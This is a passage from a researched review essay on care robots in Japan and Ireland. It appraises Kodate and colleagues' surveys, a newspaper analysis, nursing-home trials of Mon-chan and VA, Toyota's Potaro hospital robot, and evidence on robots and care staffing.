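A newer Japanese study asked robot developers as well as users. Yumi Akuta of Tokyo Healthcare University was the first author, Suwa led the research, and Kodate was the sixth of eighteen authors. The article appeared online in September 2025 and in a journal issue dated January 2026.

About 80 per cent of users would share information such as vital signs and voice recordings with health professionals for research, but only 40 to 50 per cent would share it with robot companies, according to Chiba University's *Are We Ready for Robot Caregivers?* (2025). The difference matters for home-care robots because the company that makes the device may also run the service that stores its data.

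People under 65 were the most willing to use robots, and women were slightly more willing than men. Developers were mainly concerned about safety and privacy. Users and developers who favoured robots thought protecting privacy was important and wanted to help improve the robots.

Chiba University reported 4,890 participants in the study and UCD reported nearly 5,000 people surveyed, but the results come from 1,205 people, of whom 1,122 were users and 83 were developers. The larger figure is probably the number of people the team tried to reach, though neither university explained the gap in its announcement. Suwa's group had counted that way before, in a report on an earlier Japanese questionnaire with Kodate as a co-researcher. *在宅介護ロボットの機能の明確化と実現可能性の検討に関するアンケート調査* (2018) gave 4,445 people as its subjects, based on the number of questionnaires sent out. UCD also called the study international,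 which is true of its authors, but the respondents were in Japan.

### Twenty years of newspaper stories

Kodate used newspapers again, as in the earlier work on hospitals, to study how public discussion of care robots had changed over time. For *Hopes and fears regarding care robots*, Kodate, Maeda and colleagues (2022) searched one large newspaper in each of five places for articles from January 2001 to September 2020 that mentioned robots along with ageing, care or dementia. At least two team members checked the results and kept only the relevant articles.

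| Newspaper | Place | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| *Yomiuri Shimbun* | Japan | 281 |
| *Le Monde* | France | 94 |
| *Ming Pao Daily News* | Hong Kong | 74 |
| *The Times* | Britain | 71 |
| *The Irish Times* | Ireland | 25 |

The team sorted the 545 articles into six groups: positive, negative, mixed, about Japan, about Covid-19, and other news such as events and products. Hopeful coverage was common everywhere, with newspapers presenting robots as an answer to ageing populations and a shortage of care workers, and often as a new industry. During the pandemic, *Ming Pao* described a robot that let a hospital patient in isolation see relatives by video call.

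Fears varied much more. In France and Britain, articles warned that robots could weaken human ties, take jobs or become a cheap substitute for proper care. A piece in *Le Monde* questioned paying for research that would surround people with still more machines. *The Irish Times* was the most balanced and often gave both sides in the same article. Ethical worries were very rare in *Yomiuri Shimbun*, where one company head worried instead about a shortage of engineers.

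Even concerns about loneliness led to opposite views of robots. European writers feared that robots would leave older people more isolated. But Hiroshi Ishiguro, a robot researcher at Osaka University, told *Yomiuri Shimbun* that computers and smartphones had already reduced conversation, and that shy or lonely people could talk to a robot without hesitation.

From about 2012 the European newspapers became more divided, while the Japanese and Hong Kong papers stayed largely uncritical. Kodate and colleagues suggested that French and British writers scrutinised care robots more closely once the machines were becoming a reality in their own countries. This is plausible for France and Britain, but it doesn't explain why criticism remained rare in Japan, where robots had been a domestic subject for longer. Government policy may explain Japan better. Many of the Japanese articles covered industrial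 plans, trade fairs and regional development, and official sources for such stories have little reason to raise doubts.

One newspaper cannot represent a whole country, and 25 Irish articles in almost twenty years are too few to show a trend. The team also did not report testing whether two people would sort the same article into the same group, which matters because telling "positive" from "mixed" takes judgment.

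### Is Japan naturally friendly to robots?

Many of the foreign articles described Japan as the land of robots, whose people welcome machines into private life. A common explanation is that Japanese religious tradition, which holds that spirits can live in objects, supposedly makes it easier for people to accept a robot as a companion.

Kodate has co-authored papers that disagree about the role of culture in Japanese attitudes to robots. In 2020, Suwa and colleagues suggested that Japanese respondents valued safety and accuracy partly because of a belief that gods reside in everything, including machines, and national pride in precision engineering. This explanation was a guess, since their questionnaire had no questions about religion or national pride. In 2024, Ide and colleagues, who included many of the same authors, used the same survey but rejected the idea that Japanese people are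 culturally predisposed to like robots. They argued that government, industry and universities promote robots and try to make the culture friendlier to them.

The survey results fit the later view better. Japan had the highest share of people open to home-care robots, at 77.1 per cent, against 70.3 per cent in Ireland and 52.8 per cent in Finland. These percentages include people who left the question blank. Among those who answered, the shares were about 78, 75 and 61 per cent. On that measure, Ireland is three points below Japan and fourteen above Finland, which is hard to reconcile with a divide between Japan and the West.

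Differences between the samples may also have made Japanese attitudes look more positive by comparison. Care workers made up 60 per cent of the Japanese respondents but only 37 per cent of the Finnish ones, and in Ireland professionals were keener on robots than older people were. The main Finnish region used less home-care technology than much of the country. Only 9.3 per cent of the Japanese respondents had used a care robot, although a quarter had used some kind of robot, such as a robotic pet or a vacuum cleaner.

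None of the studies measured culture separately from policy, advertising or experience, so they can't rule out some cultural effect. The newspaper study shows how the belief could last even without such an effect. Japanese papers reported the government's hopes for robots, and foreign papers then described Japan as a country that had already embraced them.

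## What happens when robots enter care, and how does Kodate think they should be governed?

In the nursing homes that Kodate and colleagues studied, older people's scores for mood and activity improved after robots arrived, and staff sometimes used the robots in ways the makers had not planned. The trials were small, and their designs make it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the robots. Kodate thinks that robots should supplement human care, and that people will trust robots only if people trust one another.

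### Trials in Japanese nursing homes

For their 2018 article, Obayashi, Kodate and Masuyama followed 67 people aged 65 or over in five nursing homes for 24 weeks. Some participants used one of three types of socially assistive robot, and a control group used none. The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning the researchers did not assign participants to groups at random.

Each participant had a personal care plan, with targets based on the World Health Organization's International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health. The classification covers what people can do, such as washing or holding a conversation, and how much they take part in social life. The robot groups improved more on their targets than the control group, with statistically significant gains in communication, self-care and social life.

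The trial's main strength is its control group, because residents may improve just because staff give them a new plan and more attention. But residents were not randomly assigned, so those who received robots may have been more alert or sociable from the start. Whoever did the scoring could probably also see who had a robot. With 67 people divided among three kinds of robot and a control group, the trial was too small to show which robot worked best.

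In *Measuring the impact of age, gender and dementia on communication-robot interventions*, Obayashi, Kodate and Masuyama (2020) then examined which residents responded. They found that people with moderate dementia benefited, and that even people with advanced dementia could react to a soft robot that did not talk. The talking robots needed better sound and controls. This kind of analysis can show who responded better but not why, because people with and without dementia differ in many other ways.

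These results led the team to develop their own robot. Obayashi, Kodate and Masuyama (2021) explained in *Assessing the Impact of an Original Soft Communicative Robot* that most talking robots had hard shells and had to stand on a bedside table, where residents struggled to hear them. After discussions with care staff, the manufacturers produced Mon-chan, a plush monster about ten centimetres long that hangs from the bedrail. They gave it a lower voice, slower speech and larger paws for gripping the rail.

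Mon-chan announces meals and activities, and it works with an infrared camera in the room. If a resident tries to get up at night, the robot asks what has happened. If the resident wants the toilet, it says staff are coming. The team also wanted residents to be able to call a nurse by voice, but dropped the idea because of its cost and the time it would take.

Thirty residents of one nursing home, with an average age of 87, had the talking version in their rooms for four weeks in February and March 2020. The researchers scored residents on two parts of the interRAI assessment, mood and behaviour, and social wellbeing, where a lower score is better. The average score fell from 11.9 to 10.2, a statistically significant change. Scores improved for 57 per cent of residents and worsened for 23 per cent. Residents showed less anger and anxiety, but they spent as much time alone as before and were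 no more willing to join activities.

The team also filmed residents for three minutes with Mon-chan talking and with Mon-chan silent. Coders rated 55.2 per cent of responses to the silent version as positive, against 42.0 per cent for the talking version, but the difference was not statistically significant. Residents with better scores on a memory and thinking test tended to respond slightly more to the silent version. This gives no reason to think that such toys work best for people with the most severe dementia, though it does not contradict the earlier finding about advanced dementia.

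The evidence is too weak to support Obayashi and colleagues' claim that Mon-chan improved residents' quality of life, because the trial had no control group. Residents' moods may have changed for other reasons, and the trial coincided with the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. The average change of 1.7 points was also small compared with the differences between residents. The four senior staff who helped design the robot also helped collect the data, although three other people analysed it. A larger trial could give some residents Mon-chan, some an ordinary soft toy and some neither, with the same amount of staff attention for everyone.

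### An air purifier in Dublin and Tokyo

The next study used observation and conversation instead of scores to examine what staff do with a robot. In *Assembling Sociality in Caring Spaces*, Kodate, Kohli and colleagues (2024) reported on the Toyota Foundation project's air-purifying robot, which spent eight weeks in the Dublin home and eight in the Tokyo one. Akara Robotics, a university spin-off in Dublin, built the robot, called VA. It cleaned the air with a filter and ultraviolet light but could not navigate on its own. Staff pushed it by its handles, had it move hands-free with an operator close by, or steered it by remote control.

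Fourteen professionals, including nurses, physiotherapists and care workers, took part, seven in each home. The researchers interviewed them, held focus groups and watched them at work in a day-care centre and a rehabilitation unit. Infection rules prevented the researchers from regularly observing older people with the robot, so most of the study's information about residents comes from staff.

In Dublin, one staff member compared VA to a Dalek, an armoured villain from the TV series *Doctor Who*, and another joked that it would listen to everything they said. Staff mostly pushed it by hand, partly for safety and partly because the rehabilitation gym's floor made it hard to move. Some staff dressed it in a hat and scarf, but these kept falling off. One physiotherapist preferred equipment without human features.

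Staff in Tokyo went much further. They queued to try the robot on its first day, and each person who learned to drive it taught the next. Within days, in consultation with the older people, they had given it a face, hair, hands and an apron. They first named it Fu-chan, after a word for wind, and later Kato-chan, from Catherine, because it came from Europe. They also played music as it moved, which reminded one of them of a float at a local festival. Older people were more excited when the operator stood out of sight and VA seemed to move by itself.

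The engineers had made VA look like a machine so that people would see it as an air purifier, not a companion. But staff in both homes made it part of social life and talked about it with the older people. In Tokyo, staff also resumed karaoke with VA running, after having stopped it because of the infection risk. Kodate and colleagues concluded that the robot helped people to be together because staff adapted it to their own home.

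VA also created work for staff, who had to watch its battery, agree on who would use it and fetch it from a charging point, which for some was in a different unit. One manager joked that VA was an easy colleague who never complained. But several staff said that listening to patients and showing empathy were central to their jobs, and one doubted that AI would ever replace this.

The study describes in detail how staff can personalise a robot, but one home per country is too few to show a difference between Irish and Japanese culture. The two homes also had different floors, and VA arrived in Tokyo as an exotic import with an engineer who stayed for a week. The hat and scarf the robot wore in Dublin suggest that the urge to dress up a robot is not unique to Japan. The researchers did not measure infections, so the staff's "peace of mind" is not evidence that the karaoke was safe.

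### Potaro and Toyota

In his hospital project, Kodate studies Potaro, a robot with no social role that carries medicines, specimens and other supplies around Toyota Memorial Hospital in central Japan. UCD calls it a "transfer robot", a term that often means a machine for moving patients, but Potaro moves only goods. Toyota Motor Corporation makes the robot, runs the hospital and funds the research.

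According to University College Dublin (2023), the study that Kodate runs there with Lechevalier and Tsujimura also involves Toyota engineers and the hospital's care professionals. It began in the month the new hospital building opened. The researchers want to know how Potaro changes the work of nurses, medical technicians and pharmacists over the long term, including their efficiency and wellbeing. They also ask what patients and others in the hospital think of it.

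The project does not appear to have published any results by late 2026. The public figures come from Toyota. In Toyota's *Coexistence With the In-Hospital Transport Robot Potaro*, an engineer reports that 24 Potaros have worked in the hospital since May 2023 and that 99 per cent of transports succeed. The engineer also reports that the robots had travelled 27,000 kilometres by January 2026, but does not define success or say how often staff had to help the robots.

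Toyota reports that Potaro worked well in staff areas, where people knew how it moved and stepped aside. In trials in areas with many patients, who did not know how it moved, the robot and the people often could not pass each other smoothly. Toyota's engineers then modified it to recognise people and change course about six metres before meeting someone. Later trials in the hospital went better, but it still had trouble with people beside or behind it.

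In Toyota's *Bring Potaro to Medical Sites as Soon as Possible!*, engineers say that after about two years, staff reported having more time to listen to anxious patients. This benefit matters most for care, but Toyota gives no measurements for it. Setting up the system took about four months. When the engineers tried Potaro at a second hospital in March 2025, they prepared the software in a few days but had trouble connecting the robots to other companies' lifts and automatic doors.

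Toyota has a commercial interest in good results and controls access to the wards, the staff and the delivery records. The researchers may still report poor results, and they could hardly study 24 robots in a working hospital without the company's help. How far readers can trust the findings will depend partly on whether Toyota could approve or delay publication and whether the researchers collected their own data. Comparing the new hospital with the old one would also mix the effect of Potaro with that of the new building, so wards or hospitals without the robot would make a better comparison.

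### Kodate's case for supplementing human care

In the October 2024 webinar, Kodate said that technology should supplement human care, not replace it. One reason to use it is that care workers are scarce in many countries, and technology can ease demanding work such as night shifts, which may otherwise put people off the job. But some managers hesitate because they fear staff will lose the ability to communicate well with the people they look after.

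Kodate worries more about socially assistive robots than about machines that help move people. If relatives and care workers do less because a robot keeps an older person company, that person may become more isolated and lack enough emotional support. Kodate also pointed out that assessments of nursing homes have often looked at specific tasks instead of care as a whole. A home could therefore complete every assessed task even if its residents had fewer people to talk to.

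There is some evidence against this worry. *Artificial intelligence-enabled social robots for facilitating social interactions in patients with dementia*, a systematic review, covers a study in which researchers placed a small talking robot called Sota among people with dementia for four days. The average number of conversations with other residents rose from 1.5 to 10.3, and with care workers from 11.3 to 14.5. Novelty could explain much of the increase over such a short period. Kodate is also concerned about what happens when a robot becomes a reason to reduce human contact. Researchers cannot test this by adding a robot to a home without changing its staffing.

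Kodate argues that confidence in AI and robots depends on trust among residents, families, professionals and managers. Someone who distrusts a care home has good reason to distrust its cameras, because the home decides who watches the footage and what happens next. Incident reporting depends on trust in the same way.

Kodate recognises that human care can be unkind. He and his colleagues recall the Áras Attracta scandal of 2014, when a television documentary exposed the abuse of disabled residents at a care home run by the state health service in the west of Ireland. The government responded in part by deciding to install cameras to watch the staff. In this case, distrust of people led to the technology, and it is doubtful whether cameras alone can restore trust.

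Both homes in the air-purifier study let local managers and staff make everyday decisions, including how long to run VA and whether to decorate it. Kodate and colleagues thought this trust in staff helped the robot succeed. That is plausible, but they had no home with strict central control for comparison. They treated how a robot's performance and features affect trust as a separate question, which Kodate and Vivek Nallur, a computer scientist at UCD, discussed in *Can Robots Care and be Trusted?* (IOS Press, 2025), in the proceedings of the 2024 Robophilosophy conference.

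Kodate also wants users, care staff and developers to work together from the design stage. For Mon-chan, the team followed the Japanese principle of *gemba*, which here means deferring to the people who do the work. Care staff spoke for residents who could not easily explain their needs, though Obayashi and colleagues acknowledged that this was not the same as involving the residents themselves. They did not compare Mon-chan with a robot designed without staff, so they could not show that joint design produced a better result.

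Potaro is a better argument for involving everyone who will encounter a robot. Toyota's in-house magazine, Toyota Times, describes candid exchanges between nurses and developers in a project that began in 2019. The resulting robot still had trouble passing patients, a problem that earlier trials with patients might have exposed.

Kodate's public advice on governance is mostly about who should take part. Kodate wants researchers, professionals, managers, policymakers and the public to discuss how automation changes relationships in care, particularly for people with cognitive impairments or disabilities. The most concrete legal proposal comes from the survey respondents who wanted a guaranteed right to human care. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much human care the right includes and who must pay for it.

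### Do robots replace care workers?

Outside research gives some support to the idea that robots can supplement staff. In *Robots and labor in the service sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) analysed a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes, of which 26 per cent used at least one robot. Most of these robots monitored residents or helped to move them. Only 2.8 per cent of homes had communication robots, so the study provides little evidence about Kodate's worry over isolation.

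Homes that buy robots may differ from other homes in ways that also affect staffing, so the researchers used differences in how many robots prefectures planned to subsidise. A subsidy makes a home more likely to buy a robot, and they argued that it has no other connection with how many people the home employs. If that is right, staffing differences associated with the subsidies show the effect of the robots.

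Using this method, Eggleston and colleagues estimated that robots led to 28 per cent more care workers and 39 per cent more nurses. All of the increase was in non-regular staff, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. Robots also made homes about 26 percentage points less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

The estimates for non-regular staff are surprisingly large. The researchers describe the effect on non-regular care workers as roughly a doubling, but on the logarithmic scale they used, their figure implies almost a tripling. It is hard to see how a few bed monitors or lifting aids could have such a large effect, especially as the subsidies typically covered half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000. A simple comparison of homes with and without robots found no clear difference in non-regular staff or in difficulty keeping workers. Prefectures that subsidised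 more robots may have differed in some other way that the researchers did not account for.

The survey also did not record working hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two part-time workers would count as having more staff even if it provided no more care. The study is fair evidence that early robots did not cause large job losses in Japanese nursing homes, but it does not show that residents received more human attention.

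Homes with robots were also more likely to have a human resources manager and to be raising wages to keep staff. This fits Kodate's emphasis on the organisation around a robot. It also means good results from well-managed homes may not carry over to struggling ones.

Giulia De Togni, who studies care robots at the University of Edinburgh, described their abilities in *Even in Japan, robots are a long way from being fully‑fledged carers* (The Conversation, May 2026; republished by Asia Times). In a Tokyo laboratory, De Togni watched a humanoid robot slowly lift a mannequin from a bed, a test that engineers had repeated hundreds of times with mixed results. For many demonstrations, engineers cleared the floor, adjusted the lighting and stood ready to step in. In some, they partly or wholly controlled the robot from a distance.

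De Togni found a large gap between these demonstrations and busy care homes, where people move suddenly and their needs keep changing. All the research participants, including robot developers, agreed that robots should never fully replace human carers. De Togni expects machines for lifting, mobility and routine monitoring to be the most widely accepted, which is close to Kodate's position. De Togni also warns that some robots will remain too expensive for all but well-funded homes and private users.

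This account describes robots as of spring 2026, and they are improving quickly. Their clumsiness protects some care jobs for now, but it is a poor long-term argument for human care. Kodate's concerns about isolation and trust would still apply if a robot could lift, wash and feed someone safely. A guarantee of human care would then matter more, because a care home could save much more money by doing without human carers.
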